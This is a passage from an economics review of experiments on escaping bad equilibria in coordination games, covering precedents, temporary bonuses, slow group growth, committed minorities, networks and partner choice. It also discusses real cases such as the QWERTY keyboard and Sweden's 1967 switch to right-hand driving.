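*How Large Looms the Ghost of the Past?* (Al-Ubaydli, 2011) separated the two explanations by assigning the precedent at random. Players chose between a safe action and a risky one that paid more if most of the group took it. In the ordinary sessions, seven people played two rounds, and then six of them split into two groups of three for a final round. In the other sessions, three people played the first two rounds with four computers that all made the same randomly determined choice. The computers were a majority,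 so their choice set the median. The three people then played the final round without the computers.

| Source of the precedent | After a good precedent, groups at the good equilibrium | After a bad precedent, groups at the good equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| The players' own choices | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Computers, by chance | 9 of 9 | 7 of 10 |

A naturally occurring precedent seemed to change the chance of a good outcome by 100 percentage points, whereas a random one changed it by 30. Al-Ubaydli also measured players' attitudes to risk by having them choose between lotteries. In both kinds of session, people who took the safe action in the first round were more risk-averse on average. This supports the view that cautious people create bad precedents and then stick to them partly out of caution.

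The 30-point effect is uncertain, with a p-value of 0.08 from 19 groups. It may also understate the effect of a precedent that people create themselves. When computers force the bad outcome, everyone knows that the others chose the safe action because they had to, so players learn little from the precedent about what the others will do once the computers have gone. They would learn more from seeing the others choose the safe action freely. Al-Ubaydli acknowledges that telling players about the computers could have affected the comparison. The true effect in ordinary groups probably lies between the two estimates.

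### The same game, approached from two directions

Romero (2011), in *The Effect of Hysteresis on Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games*, let groups create their own history but controlled the incentives that led to it. Hysteresis means that an outcome depends on how conditions reached their present state as well as on the conditions themselves. For example, iron can stay magnetic after a magnet is removed.

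In Romero's experiment, each member of a four-person group chose either high effort (6) or low effort (1.5). Each player earned the lowest effort in the group, minus a cost c per unit of their own effort. Half of the groups started with c slightly below zero, where high effort is the best choice whatever others do, and the other half started with c slightly above one, where low effort is always best. Over 60 rounds, Romero gradually moved c to the other extreme and back.

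When c is 0.5, each player earns $3 if all choose high effort and $0.75 if all choose low, but a player who chooses high effort loses $1.50 if anyone else chooses low. A player should therefore choose high effort only if at least about 79 percent sure that each of the other three will do the same. Every group played this game twice, for three rounds each time.

| How c had reached 0.5 | Rounds in which all four chose high effort |
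|---|---|
| First rise from a low cost | 85% |
| First fall from a high cost | 13% |
| Return after a spell of low cost | 69% |
| Return after a spell of high cost | 56% |

Romero chose which groups started with a low cost, so a difference in temperament can't easily explain the 72-point gap between the first two rows. Among groups that had been failing, a temporary fall in the cost raised the success rate from 13 to 69 percent. A temporary rise had a smaller effect. Groups that had coordinated on high effort, then went through a period when it was never worthwhile, still coordinated on it 56 percent of the time after the cost came back down.

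A good precedent can sustain high effort even when players have little incentive left to choose it. When the cost of effort had risen to 0.99, joint high effort paid only about 4 cents more than low effort, and a player who chose high effort lost $4.44 if a partner chose low effort. High effort made sense only for a player who thought each of the others was at least 99.7 percent likely to choose it too. Two-thirds of the players in the groups that had started with a low cost still chose high effort.

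### Raising the reward for coordinating

A manager could use this effect by paying people more for coordinating until they do, and then reducing the pay. Brandts and Cooper (2004), in *A Change Would Do You Good*, tested this with "firms" of four players, who each chose to work 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40 hours on a task. Each player received 200 points, minus 5 for each hour of their own work, plus a bonus for each hour worked by whoever worked least.

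The bonus was 6 points in the first ten rounds. A player who moved from 0 to 10 hours therefore lost 50 points if anyone stayed at 0 and gained 10 if everyone moved. The move was worthwhile only for a player who was at least 94 percent sure that each of the other three would also move. By round 10, the lowest effort was zero in 45 of the 58 firms.

Then 48 firms received a higher bonus of 8, 10 or 14 points. At 14, moving from 0 to 10 hours gains 90 points if everyone moves, so the confidence needed falls to about 71 percent. (Brandts and Cooper give 76 percent, but their payoffs imply the lower figure.) Ten rounds later, the lowest effort had risen in 33 of the 48. Firms that kept the bonus of 6 also had a pause and an announcement but did not improve, so a fresh start alone was not enough.

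Large increases in the bonus worked no better than small ones. Among firms that had been stuck at zero, all four players reached 40 hours in 7 of the 24 that received the largest bonus, compared with 8 of the 14 that received a smaller one. Cooper and Brandts (2006) also report this pattern in the published version. Their explanation is that a higher bonus gives everyone a reason to try at the same moment, and each player knows that the others have seen it too, which makes the announcement at least as important as the money.

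Players who raised their effort by one level achieved little. Firms did better in the long run when more of their four players jumped by at least two levels at once, because the others then tended to follow. Players could see everyone's effort, not just the lowest, so they noticed when someone jumped first. In a related experiment, Brandts and Cooper found that firms were much less likely to recover when players saw only the lowest effort.

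When the bonus later fell from 14 to 10, average effort kept rising. When the bonus fell back to 6, effort dropped sharply but stayed above its original level. Of the eight firms that had escaped zero before this larger cut, four maintained or recovered their effort. Firms recovered if the others held steady for a few rounds after a colleague reduced their effort, and declined if the others cut their own effort in response.

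These lasting gains contrast with the experiment at Texas A&M, where removing the cost of effort produced near-perfect behaviour that disappeared as soon as the cost returned. The most likely reason is group size. With a bonus of 10, a player in a firm of four needed to be 79 percent sure of each colleague, while a student in a group of 15 needed to be 95 percent sure of each of the others. Temporary incentives can create a good precedent, but people still have to believe that everyone will follow it.

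### Growing a group slowly

Real organisations with thousands of members do coordinate, which is puzzling if groups of eight almost always fail. Weber suggested that large groups succeed because they start small. Two people can easily settle on high effort, and each newcomer then joins a group with a record of success.

He tested this with groups of 12 in the minimum-effort game. In the growing groups, two people played alone for several rounds, and then others joined, nearly always one at a time, on a schedule that everyone knew. In nine groups, the newcomers had seen the lowest effort anyone chose in each earlier round. In three groups, they waited in another room and knew nothing about the earlier rounds.

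| How the group of 12 was formed | Lowest effort in its fourth round at full size, group by group |
|---|---|
| All 12 started together | 1, 1, 1, 1, 4 |
| Grew slowly, newcomers knew the history | 1, 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 5, 7, 7 |
| Grew slowly, newcomers did not know the history | 1, 1, 1 |

Among the groups that started with all 12 members, the only one whose lowest effort was still 4 later fell to 1 as well. Of the nine groups with informed newcomers, five kept the lowest effort at 3 or above for at least two rounds at full size, and three of those reached 7. The groups that eventually failed stayed above 1 until they had at least nine members.

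Slow growth helps because people only have to worry about one stranger at a time. Twelve people who start together must each be about 94 percent sure of every other person. Suppose 11 people have worked well together, and each is 99 percent sure that each colleague will continue. When a twelfth joins, they need to be only about 55 percent sure of the newcomer. Slow growth fails if the newcomer doesn't know the group's history. In each of the three groups with uninformed newcomers, at least six of the ten newcomers chose less than 7 on their first turn.

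Growth can also create a bad precedent. In one group, the minimum effort fell by one level several times when someone joined. Members came to expect this and lowered their effort in advance. Weber also describes an experiment in which participants acted as managers and decided how quickly to add people. All four managers expanded too fast at first, and effort fell. Two of them started again more slowly and ended with groups of 12 at minimum efforts of 6 and 7.

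The evidence for growth is encouraging but not conclusive. If each group counts as a single observation, the difference between growing with a known history and starting at full size is only weakly significant (p ≈ 0.1). Weber's method also applies to building a large group, so a group already stuck in a bad equilibrium needs another remedy. Letting people leave is one possibility. *Efficient Large-Size Coordination via Voluntary Group Formation* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2017) let players exit and groups merge in a weak-link game in which larger groups could earn more. Large groups with efficient outcomes came to prevail in most communities. Small "seed" groups set a norm of maximal effort, and people who had doubted it at first eventually adopted it.

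### Committed minorities

None of these methods relies on people who will act first whatever the others do. Such people would help very little in the minimum-effort game. If four members of a group of 16 were certain to choose 7, the other 12 would still need to be 93.9 percent confident in one another, down from 95.5 percent. Committed people can do much more when members meet in pairs, because each convert makes the new choice more attractive to the next person.

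In *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention* (2018), Damon Centola, Joshua Becker and colleagues tested whether a minority could overturn an established convention. People in online groups of 20 to 30 met in changing pairs and tried to give the same name to a picture, earning money when they matched. Once a group had settled on a name, the experimenters introduced confederates who always used the same alternative name. The new name took over only in groups where confederates made up about a quarter or more of the members.

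Both names paid the same, so the critical share was one half. A quarter was enough because people judged what was common from a limited number of recent meetings. Suppose someone remembers the last 12 and switches if at least seven of those partners used the new name. The chance of meeting that many is about 1.4 percent if 25 percent of the population uses the new name, but only about 0.07 percent if 15 percent does. Each person who switches makes it more likely that others will. With a longer memory, chance matters less, so the minority has to be larger.

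The confederates also had an advantage over ordinary pioneers because they did not mind losing money. James Andreoni, Nikos Nikiforakis and Simon Siegenthaler studied the problem ordinary pioneers face in *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments* (2021). In their experiment, participants' preferences gradually shifted away from the option that the group had been using. Nobody was told to abandon it first, and anyone who did risked a penalty for failing to match.

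The tipping share in such a design depends on the mismatch penalty relative to the gain from change. Suppose people meet at random, the new option is worth 1 point more to everyone, and each mismatch deducts 2 points. The new option becomes the better choice once more than 25 percent have adopted it. If the penalty is 10 points, the share rises to 45 percent, even though people want the change just as much.

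A threshold model of this kind correctly predicted in 96 percent of cases whether a group would abandon its old norm. Many groups kept a norm that had become harmful to them, even when members could set the penalty for nonconformity, because they set it too high. Helping people see that others would also gain from the change allowed most groups to make it. The people who moved first tended to be more tolerant of risk and to dislike conformity more. The tipping point of a quarter of the population therefore fits one set of payoffs and one way of learning, and is not universal.

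Two recent studies extend these designs to artificial intelligence. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) had language-model agents play a naming game in pairs. The agents settled on shared names without central direction, and committed minorities could overturn them, as in human groups. A population could also develop a collective preference for certain names when its agents showed none individually. In *Cooperation and coordination when others may use AI*, Atella-Suri and Kube (2026) found that people who could not use AI made less effort in a weakest-link game if they knew that other group members might consult it. They also expected less effort from those members and felt more socially distant from them. The share of people willing to match others' effort stayed about the same, which suggests that possible AI use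 lowered effort by making people more pessimistic about one another.

### Leaving an inferior platform

A common example of a group stuck at a bad equilibrium is one that keeps using an established technology after a better one arrives. Hossain and Morgan (2009) found little experimental support for this example. In *Platform Selection in the Lab*, Heggedal and Helland (2014) replicated that result and then found a way to reverse it.

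In both experiments, four people, two of each type (like buyers and sellers), chose between two trading platforms. Each player wanted both players of the other type on their own platform and the rival of their own type on the other one. For the first five rounds, everyone had to use one platform. A second then opened, and players could choose between them for ten more rounds. In one game, each player earned 7 points after fees if all four used the worse platform and 9 if all four used the better one.

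When the worse platform started with a monopoly, players in the replication had some trouble at first, but after the eighth round at least 80 percent chose the better one whenever they could. Each group had only four players, and the opening of a second platform gave all of them an obvious moment to move, much as the higher bonus did in Brandts and Cooper's experiment.

Heggedal and Helland then changed a single payoff. If a player was on the worse platform with both customers while the rival was on the better one, that player now received 19 points instead of 8. This situation does not occur in any equilibrium, and the change affects neither the set of equilibria in which no player randomizes nor the worst payoff from either platform. Yet the better platform's share fell below 30 percent for the last ten rounds. The better platform was still risk-dominant by Harsanyi and Selten's definition,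 so a conflict between Pareto dominance and risk dominance cannot explain the failure. Heggedal and Helland attribute it to simple learning, in which players return to a choice that once earned them many points.

The critical shares suggest that the change matters more than it appears to. They follow from the mixed equilibria that Heggedal and Helland calculated for this game and for a second one, which they changed in a similar way.

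| Game | Critical share of the better platform | Result when the worse platform came first |
|---|---|---|
| First game, original payoffs | 37% | Most players moved to the better platform |
| First game, one payoff raised | 49% | Most players stayed on the worse platform |
| Second game, original payoffs | 44% | Most players moved to the better platform |
| Second game, one payoff raised | 54% | Coordination on the better platform broke down |

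In the first game, a player who thought each of the others equally likely to choose either platform would have expected to earn 1.5 points more from the better one under the original payoffs, but only about 0.1 more after the change. After five rounds together on the worse platform, players had good reason to think the others slightly more likely to stay than to leave, and that was enough to make staying the better choice.

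Heggedal and Helland also found that an initial monopoly for the worse platform made later coordination on the better one less likely, whereas earlier platform experiments had found no such effect. Claudia Keser, Irina Suleymanova and Christian Wey reached a compatible result in *Technology Adoption in Markets with Network Effects* (2012). Their participants' choices depended both on which technology paid more when everyone used it and on how many users each needed to be worth choosing.

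## Laboratory experiments on networks

In most of the groups described so far, everyone affected everyone else directly. The models predict that people with only a few neighbours are more likely to end up hunting hare, since two adjacent hare hunters can lead everyone else on a circle to switch to hare. Claudia Keser, Karl-Martin Ehrhart and Siegfried Berninghaus found support for this in *Coordination and local interaction* (1998). Fixed groups of three quickly coordinated on the payoff-dominant equilibrium, while people arranged in a circle eventually coordinated on the risk-dominant one. But in several later experiments, people on circles and other networks reached the payoff-dominant equilibrium.

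### Circles and groups of three

*Conventions and Local Interaction Structures* (Berninghaus, Ehrhart and Keser, 2000) combines the 1998 data with four new designs. Joint stag paid each player 90 points and joint hare 80. If the two chose differently, the hare hunter got 60 and the stag hunter 10, so the critical share of stag was 70 percent. Each player chose one action for all their neighbours and kept the same neighbours for 20 rounds. Some designs paid the average payoff from these neighbours, and others paid the lowest. Eight populations of students played each design.

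| Network | Payoff that counted | Chose hare in round 1 | Chose hare over all rounds | Populations that reached joint stag | Populations that reached joint hare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of 3 | Lowest | 29% | 15% | 7 | 2 |
| Circle of 8, two neighbours each | Lowest | 47% | 75% | 1 | 8 |
| Groups of 3 | Average | 25% | 12% | 8 | 1 |
| Circle of 8, two neighbours each | Average | 31% | 28% | 5 | 2 |
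| Circle of 16, four neighbours each | Average | 47% | 34% | 4 | 1 |
| Lattice of 16, four neighbours each | Average | 51% | 61% | 1 | 5 |

The last two columns count populations in which everyone chose the same action in at least one round, so a population can appear in both. The first two rows show the 1998 data. Berninghaus and colleagues state in their introduction that all eight of those circles ended at joint hare, but in their detailed results only four did.

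Eight-person circles had very different results depending on whether a player's lowest or average payoff counted, although best replies are the same in both cases. A player with one stag-hunting and one hare-hunting neighbour should hunt hare either way, but hunting stag instead earns 50 points less when the lowest payoff counts and only 20 less when the average does.

If everyone made best replies to the last round, a single hare hunter would rule out joint stag, because both neighbours would hunt hare in the next round. A circle could therefore reach joint stag only if all eight people started with stag. When the average counted, 69 percent of people started with stag, which gives a circle about a 5 percent chance of a unanimous start. Yet five of the eight circles reached joint stag, and four of them stayed there.

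Hare often failed to spread because subjects usually didn't copy a single neighbour. Subjects who had just hunted stag and seen one of their two neighbours hunt hare switched to hare 20 percent of the time when the average payoff counted, and 35 percent when the lowest did. Hare hunters with two stag-hunting neighbours stuck with hare 49 percent of the time under the average rule and 42 percent under the lowest-payoff rule. A lone hare hunter and the two neighbours would therefore make about 0.9 hare choices in the next round under the average rule (0.49 plus twice 0.20) and 1.1 under the lowest-payoff rule, so hare tends to die out under the first and spread under the second. This calculation is rough because it averages over different people and rounds, but it fits what happened.

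Boun My, Willinger and Ziegelmeyer (2006), in *Structure d'interactions et problème de coordination*, found a similar sensitivity to payoffs. They compared 12 groups in which everyone could meet with 12 in which people met only their neighbours on a circle, using games with critical shares of 54, 67 and 80 percent. On a circle, these shares all imply the same best replies, because stag is worth choosing only if both neighbours choose it. But the circles settled on hare more often when hare was more attractive. Most first choices were stag, and a group's first choices strongly influenced which equilibrium it reached. Circles settled no faster than the other groups, although Ellison's model predicts they should.

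### Lattices, small worlds and cliques

Subjects on the 16-person circle and the 16-person lattice received identical instructions. They knew that they had four neighbours and that those neighbours had other neighbours, but not how the network was arranged. Still, subjects on the lattice chose hare significantly more often over the 20 rounds than those on the circle.

Berninghaus and colleagues suggest that the lattice made behaviour less stable. Neighbours on the circle have some other neighbours in common, while neighbours on the lattice have none. People changed their choice in 14 percent of decisions on the lattice and 11 percent on the circle. Those who had seen more changes among their neighbours were more likely to hunt hare. Simulated players using the same decision rule on both networks also switched more on the lattice. An equilibrium with both stag and hare hunters was possible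 on the lattice, but no population reached one.

Cassar (2007), in *Coordination and cooperation in local, random and small world networks*, found a tendency towards the payoff-dominant equilibrium on every network tested. Antonioni, Cacault and colleagues (2013), in *Coordination on Networks*, report that Cassar's experiment had 18 people, with four neighbours each on average, play for about 80 rounds with a critical share of two thirds. Most runs started with a lot of stag and ended with everyone choosing it. Cassar reports significantly more stag in small-world networks, which combine tightly connected neighbourhoods with short paths between distant people. Antonioni and colleagues doubt this result because the differences were small and there were only ten runs across the three types of network.

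Their own experiment tested whether cliques hold a population back. In each of four sessions, 20 students played on four networks, with 30 rounds on each. Joint stag paid 5, joint hare 3, stag alone 1 and hare against stag 4, so the critical share was again two thirds. Everyone had five neighbours. In two of the networks the links were random, and in the other two each person's neighbours were the four other members of their clique and one outsider.

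About 85 percent of subjects started with stag. On the random network, stag is the better choice only for someone with at least four stag-hunting neighbours out of five. If people made best replies, the share choosing stag would therefore fall to about 84 percent, then to about 81, and keep falling. In a clique network, groups of stag hunters can sustain their choice, as can groups of hare hunters. Simulations with best replies therefore predicted about 31 percent fewer stag hunters on the random networks than on the clique networks.

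In the laboratory, subjects chose stag about equally often on both networks. Three quarters of the cliques ended with all five members hunting stag. In two of the eight clique networks, some cliques settled on stag and others on hare, as Morris's account of cohesive groups allows. Subjects became more likely to hunt stag as more neighbours did, but their behaviour changed only slightly at the two-thirds threshold. They were 50 to 57 percentage points more likely to choose stag if they had chosen it in the previous round. When Antonioni and colleagues put the subjects' actual decision rule into the simulations, the difference between the networks disappeared.

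Frey, Corten and Buskens (2013), in *Equilibrium selection in network coordination games*, also found that the shape of the network did not affect the chance of reaching the payoff-dominant equilibrium. Inexperienced groups reached an equilibrium by adjusting to one another, while subjects who had already played the game coordinated on the payoff-dominant equilibrium even though the other was risk-dominant. Each network had only six people, so distant neighbourhoods had little room to develop differently.

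### Are costly mistakes rarer?

The basic long-run models treat every mistake as equally likely. Mäs and Nax (2016), in *A behavioral study of “noise” in coordination games*, tested this in an experiment on networks. They found that 96 percent of decisions were best replies to the previous round. People deviated less often when deviating cost them more, and some people deviated more than others.

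In the stag hunt with payoffs of 4, 0 and 3, if the chance of a mistake falls exponentially with the payoff lost, the difficulty of moving a large population is the total payoff lost through the mistakes required. The first person to try stag among hare hunters loses 3, and the loss shrinks to zero by the time 75 percent hunt stag. The average loss is 1.5 over three quarters of the population, or 1.125 per member of the whole population. For a switch from stag to hare, the loss shrinks from 1 to zero over a quarter of the population, which comes to 0.125 per member. Leaving joint hare is therefore nine times as hard as leaving joint stag, compared with three times if only the number of mistakes matters. The ratio of Harsanyi and Selten's products of deviation losses is also nine to one.

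The prediction changes if people deviate deliberately, and only towards an equilibrium they prefer. Hare hunters will then sometimes try stag, but stag hunters will never try hare, so the population hunts stag in the long run.

Lim and Neary (2016), in *An Experimental Investigation of Stochastic Adjustment Dynamics*, looked for all three kinds of mistake. In each of 12 sessions, 20 people in Hong Kong played for 200 rounds, and each person's payoff depended on what all the others did. The larger of two groups preferred to coordinate on one action and the smaller group on the other. About 92 percent of choices were best replies. Deviations became less common over time, but they were frequent enough to move every session between the basins of different equilibria at least five times.

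Many of the deviations looked deliberate. Subjects who had just deviated did so again about half the time, while those who had just made a best reply deviated 3 to 4 percent of the time. Some subjects said afterwards that they wanted to signal unhappiness with the current outcome. When the larger group's favourite was everyone's best reply, members of that group deviated 1 to 7 percent of the time, while members of the smaller group deviated 18 to 35 percent of the time.

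These figures are relevant to Bergin and Lipman's argument that satisfied people may experiment less. In their notation, where the mistake rate is ε at the worse equilibrium and ε^α at the better one, the figures give an α of about 2.4 to 2.6. When the smaller group's favourite was the best reply, α was 1.3 and 2.0 in two of the games and much higher in the third. Most of these values exceed the 1.5 needed to favour the better equilibrium in Bergin and Lipman's own example, but the stag hunt needs more than 3. The comparison is also biased towards stag, because in the first game a member of the dissatisfied group lost less by deviating alone (33 points) than a member of the satisfied group (57 points), whereas in the stag hunt the dissatisfied hare hunters have more to lose.

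Lim and Neary conclude that the chance of a deviation depended on the best reply's payoff but not on the deviation's payoff. The two effects are hard to separate, because when more people choose a player's best action, its payoff rises and the other action's payoff falls. When the best reply has a higher payoff, a player therefore usually loses more by deviating. The effect of the best reply's payoff was also clear only in the third game, so the experiment is weak evidence against Mäs and Nax.

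Lim and Neary's three games do show that the kind of mistake can change the long-run prediction:

| Sizes of the two groups | If all mistakes are equally likely | If costly mistakes are rarer | If people deviate only towards their favourite | Where populations eventually settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 and 9 | Smaller group's favourite | Smaller group's favourite | Smaller group's favourite | Smaller group's favourite |
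| 12 and 8 | Larger group's favourite | Larger group's favourite | Smaller group's favourite | Larger group's favourite |
| 15 and 5 | Larger group's favourite | Smaller group's favourite | Smaller group's favourite | Larger group's favourite |

The simplest assumption predicted the outcomes of all three games, even though it described individual mistakes badly. But these models describe long-run behavior, which 200 rounds with a declining error rate do not reproduce, and with only three games the match could easily be luck.

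### Choosing partners

When people can choose whom to deal with, stag hunters can refuse to hunt with hare hunters. Suppose a refused partner earns nothing from that meeting. A hare hunter then gets 3 only from other hare hunters, while a stag hunter still gets 4 from other stag hunters and loses nothing by refusing hare hunters. If a share x of the population hunts stag, stag is the better choice when 4x is greater than 3(1 − x), so the share of stag hunters above which stag is the better choice falls from 75 to about 43 percent. Exclusion turns the stag hunt into a pure coordination game, in which the better equilibrium is also risk-dominant.

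In *Efficient Coordination in Weakest-Link Games* (2016), Arno Riedl, Ingrid Rohde and Martin Strobel let people choose their partners in a game like the minimum-effort game. Groups reached the fully efficient equilibrium whatever their size, while large groups with fixed partners usually fail to. In the early rounds, people who made a high effort excluded those who didn't, and the excluded players learned to raise their effort. *Free Neighborhood Choice Boosts Socially Optimal Outcomes in Stag-Hunt Coordination Problem* extends the finding to the stag hunt. Corbae and Duffy (2008) and Corten and Buskens (2010) also found that people who formed their own links played the payoff-dominant equilibrium more often than theory predicts.

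People can exclude hare hunters only if they know who hunts hare and have enough other partners. A member of a fixed team or someone with only one possible supplier can't do this.

### Why people on fixed networks reach joint stag

Exclusion can't explain the results on circles and other fixed networks. Short sessions don't explain the results on circles either, because hare should spread quickly there. If everyone made best replies, two adjacent hare hunters would convert a circle of eight in three rounds, and the experiments lasted at least 20 rounds.

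A small network is more likely than a large one to start without any hare hunters, but the chance was still only about 5 percent with eight people in the Karlsruhe experiment with average payoffs. It would have been about 4 percent for 20 people who each started with stag 85 percent of the time. None of these experiments used a network of hundreds of people, where a cluster of hare hunters would be almost certain to appear somewhere.

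Hopeful first moves clearly help populations reach joint stag, but they don't fully explain it. On the circle of 16, only 53 percent of subjects started with stag, well below the critical share of 70 percent, yet four of the eight populations still reached joint stag. *Effects of Network Characteristics on Reaching the Payoff-Dominant Equilibrium in Coordination Games* suggests that subjects may also care about their neighbours' payoffs, which would make stag less risky for them. In the Karlsruhe game, someone who weights a neighbour's payoff at 20 percent and their own at 80 percent needs to be only 60 percent sure that the neighbour will play stag to choose it too. None of the experiments measured how much subjects cared about their neighbours' payoffs, so this explanation remains a guess.

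People may also hunt stag at a loss to win their neighbours over. When one neighbour had hunted stag and the other hare, subjects on the eight-person circle with average payoffs chose hare 40 percent of the time in the first ten rounds and 60 percent in the last ten. This rise would fit the explanation if a sacrifice is worth more when many rounds remain. Berninghaus and colleagues point out that the same pattern would appear if subjects started out optimistic and gradually lost hope.

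Changing the length of the game can help distinguish these explanations. Berninghaus and Ehrhart (1998) found that groups were more likely to reach the payoff-dominant equilibrium when they played more rounds. This favours deliberate investment, although a longer game also gives people more time to succeed by luck. *Overcoming Coordination Failure in a Critical Mass Game* (Masiliūnas, 2017) provides more direct evidence, from groups without a network. After choosing an action, players could pay to show it to the others. Half the groups escaped coordination failure when this was cheap, and none did when it was expensive. Players who cared only about the current round would have had no reason to pay even the low price.

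## Evidence from real conventions and technologies

Experimenters set the payoffs in laboratory games, so they know when a group has stayed on the worse of two platforms. With real conventions, people usually disagree about whether the alternative is better. A population may keep an old keyboard or custom because it is stuck or because the alternative is no better, and observers can have trouble telling which.

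### What would show that a population is stuck?

To show that people are stuck at a worse equilibrium, one has to show that the alternative would be better for nearly all of them, that it would sustain itself once they reached it, and that individuals keep the old option only because others do. Someone who would keep the old option even if everyone else switched isn't held back by a coordination problem.

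Switching costs make it harder to judge whether an alternative technology is better. *QWERTY, Lock-In and Path Dependence* describes people as locked in when the gain from a new technology does not exceed the cost of switching, so that keeping the old one is a Nash equilibrium but not an efficient one. This description is too broad because it includes cases where switching would make everyone worse off. Suppose a new standard would give each user an extra 1 a year for ten years, and switching costs 15. Users would have been better off starting with the new standard, but they would lose by switching now, even if they all switched together. If switching costs 6 and is worthwhile only if others switch too, users are stuck with the old standard even though they would all gain by switching together.

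### The QWERTY keyboard

The best-known alleged case is the standard typewriter keyboard. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, traced it to the inventor Christopher Sholes, who rearranged the keys of his early machine to stop its typebars from jamming. Remington took over production in 1873, but at the start of the 1880s the United States probably had only about 5,000 QWERTY machines. Some rival machines used the "Ideal" layout, whose ten home-row letters can spell more than 70 percent of English words.

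In David's account, touch typing turned the choice of keyboard into a coordination problem. Offices wanted machines that typists knew how to use, and typists wanted to learn the layout that offices had. Retraining a typist was expensive and changing a machine's layout was cheap, so manufacturers adapted their machines to the typists. Between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of machines with the Ideal layout began to offer QWERTY as well.

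David used a model by the economist Brian Arthur to explain how a small early lead could have decided which keyboard won. The model has increasing returns, meaning that a technology becomes more attractive as more people adopt it. Suppose two keyboards start with one typist each, and a newcomer's chance of choosing a keyboard is proportional to the square of its number of typists. In a model of this kind, one keyboard eventually takes over almost the whole market, and the early choices largely determine which. Even if the better keyboard gets double weight, there is about a 10 percent chance that every newcomer will choose the worse one, and a higher chance that the worse one eventually wins.

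In the model, a worse keyboard could have won, but David also claimed that one did. He thought the keyboard August Dvorak patented in the 1930s was better than QWERTY, and cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which faster typing on Dvorak's layout repaid the cost of retraining within ten days. If Dvorak's keyboard was better, it was probably risk-dominant too, like the better of the two messaging services, so only history and the cost of retraining could explain why people kept QWERTY.

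In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), Liebowitz and Margolis found "virtually no evidence" that QWERTY is inferior. *Typing Errors* (1996), a shorter version they wrote for the magazine Reason, describes the flaws in the Navy study. In that study, 14 typists who switched to Dvorak became 75 percent faster, while 18 who trained further on QWERTY became 28 percent faster. But the Navy report compared the Dvorak group's first test with its last, and the average of the QWERTY group's first four tests with the average of its last four. Liebowitz and Margolis calculated that averaging the early tests alone cut the QWERTY group's measured gain by almost half. Dvorak, who owned the patent on the Dvorak layout, reportedly ran the experiment himself.

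Later tests gave much less encouraging results for his keyboard:

| Test | Typists retrained on Dvorak | Result |
|---|---|---|
| US Navy, 1944 | 14 | 75% faster after 83 hours |
| General Services Administration, 1956 | 10 | Needed well over 100 hours to regain their old speed |
| Western Electric, 1973 | 6 | 2.6% faster after 104 hours |
| Oregon State University, 1978 | Not listed | Reached up to 97.6% of their old speed after 100 hours |

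With a 2.6 percent gain in speed, a typist would have to type for about 4,000 hours to recover the time spent on training. The 1956 test also had a proper comparison group of ten equally skilled typists. Once the retrained typists had regained their old speed, they continued practising on Dvorak while the comparison group practised on QWERTY, and the QWERTY typists improved faster.

This is good evidence against retraining experienced typists, though the groups were small. It is weaker evidence about beginners, because the retrained typists had old habits to overcome. Beginners matter for David's argument because a population can also switch keyboards by teaching the next generation a different layout.

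Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, argue that QWERTY was not a historical accident. Typebars jammed when a typist struck two neighbouring bars in quick succession, so Sholes put letters that rarely occur together on neighbouring bars. Typing the 145,000 words of Mark Twain's *Life on the Mississippi* would strike neighbouring bars in succession 146 times with QWERTY, compared with 2,358 times with Dvorak's layout on the same machine. This explains why QWERTY was a good choice in the 1870s, but doesn't show that it is the best layout for a computer, which has no typebars. Galbraith and Kay think QWERTY is still efficient because common letter sequences tend to alternate between hands, but they counted only the ten most frequent pairs and five most frequent triples of letters.

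Computers provide a better test of whether people keep QWERTY only because others do. Anyone can now change the keyboard layout on their own computer, usually for free, without waiting for an employer or anyone else. Few people do. Most users apparently either expect too little benefit to justify learning a new layout or have never considered it. Some coordination problem remains, because schools teach QWERTY and people sometimes use each other's computers, but it is much weaker than the one typists faced in 1890.

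David's case remains a plausible explanation of why the industry settled on one keyboard so quickly, but the evidence doesn't show that most people would be better off with another one. It also doesn't support the broader conclusion of Liebowitz and Margolis, who treat the failure of QWERTY's rivals as a sign that those rivals had no real advantage. In the platform experiments, players sometimes stayed on a platform that the experimenters had made worse. Heggedal and Helland note that historians of such cases disagree about how serious the coordination problems were.

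### Sweden changes sides

At 5 a.m. on Sunday, 3 September 1967, Swedish drivers moved from the left side of the road to the right. Choosing a side is close to a pure coordination game, because a head-on collision is equally bad whichever side a driver chooses. Among Swedes alone, the two sides were about equally good. The government preferred the right because the neighbouring countries drove on that side and because it expected cross-border traffic to grow from 1.5 million vehicles in 1955 to at least 15 million in 1970.

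No group of pioneers could have started this change. Suppose the payoff is 1.1 for matching on the right, 1 for matching on the left, and −100 for a mismatch. The critical share for driving on the right is then 49.98 percent, and a driver who switches before that share is reached will probably crash. *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation* (Mackie 1996) gives a real example from Pakistan, where people drive on the left. A religious party told the pious to drive on the right, but withdrew the order within two weeks, after several serious accidents.

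Sweden therefore had to change everyone's expectations at once. Baldwin describes how it did this in *Sweden Changes to Right-Hand Driving*. In 1963 Parliament voted for the change, which left four years to rebuild junctions and buses. Workers put up new signs in advance and covered many of them until the day of the switch. The authorities stopped traffic for five hours in most of the country, and nearly 150,000 volunteers helped people cross busy streets. Drivers did not practise beforehand, because simulations had shown that those who tried driving on the right and then returned to the left made more mistakes.

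The change cost an estimated 600 million kronor or more, about $120 million at the time, or $15 for each of Sweden's 8 million people. Slightly more than half went on converting vehicles, about 40 percent on roads and traffic controls, and only about 5 percent on information and training. Delay had raised the cost, which officials estimated at only 16 million kronor in 1943 and 215 million in 1959.

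It is less clear that Swedes had been stuck at a worse equilibrium. In a 1955 referendum, 83 percent voted to keep driving on the left. A vote lets people choose together, so those who voted against the change were not simply waiting for others to switch. They may have thought that driving on the right was no better, or not worth the cost of switching. Almost two months after the change, 57 percent of people approved of it and 20 percent disapproved, but by then the money had been spent and switching back would have cost more.

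Accident figures don't settle the matter either. There were far fewer fatal accidents than usual in the first two months. According to the Adam Smith Institute's *When Sweden switched driving lanes*, motor insurance claims initially fell by 40 percent because people drove more carefully, but accidents had returned to their old level by 1969. The government had also lowered speed limits, and Stockholm had redesigned its traffic routes. One reason for the change was to reduce accidents involving foreign drivers, but national totals can't show whether it did.

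### The end of footbinding

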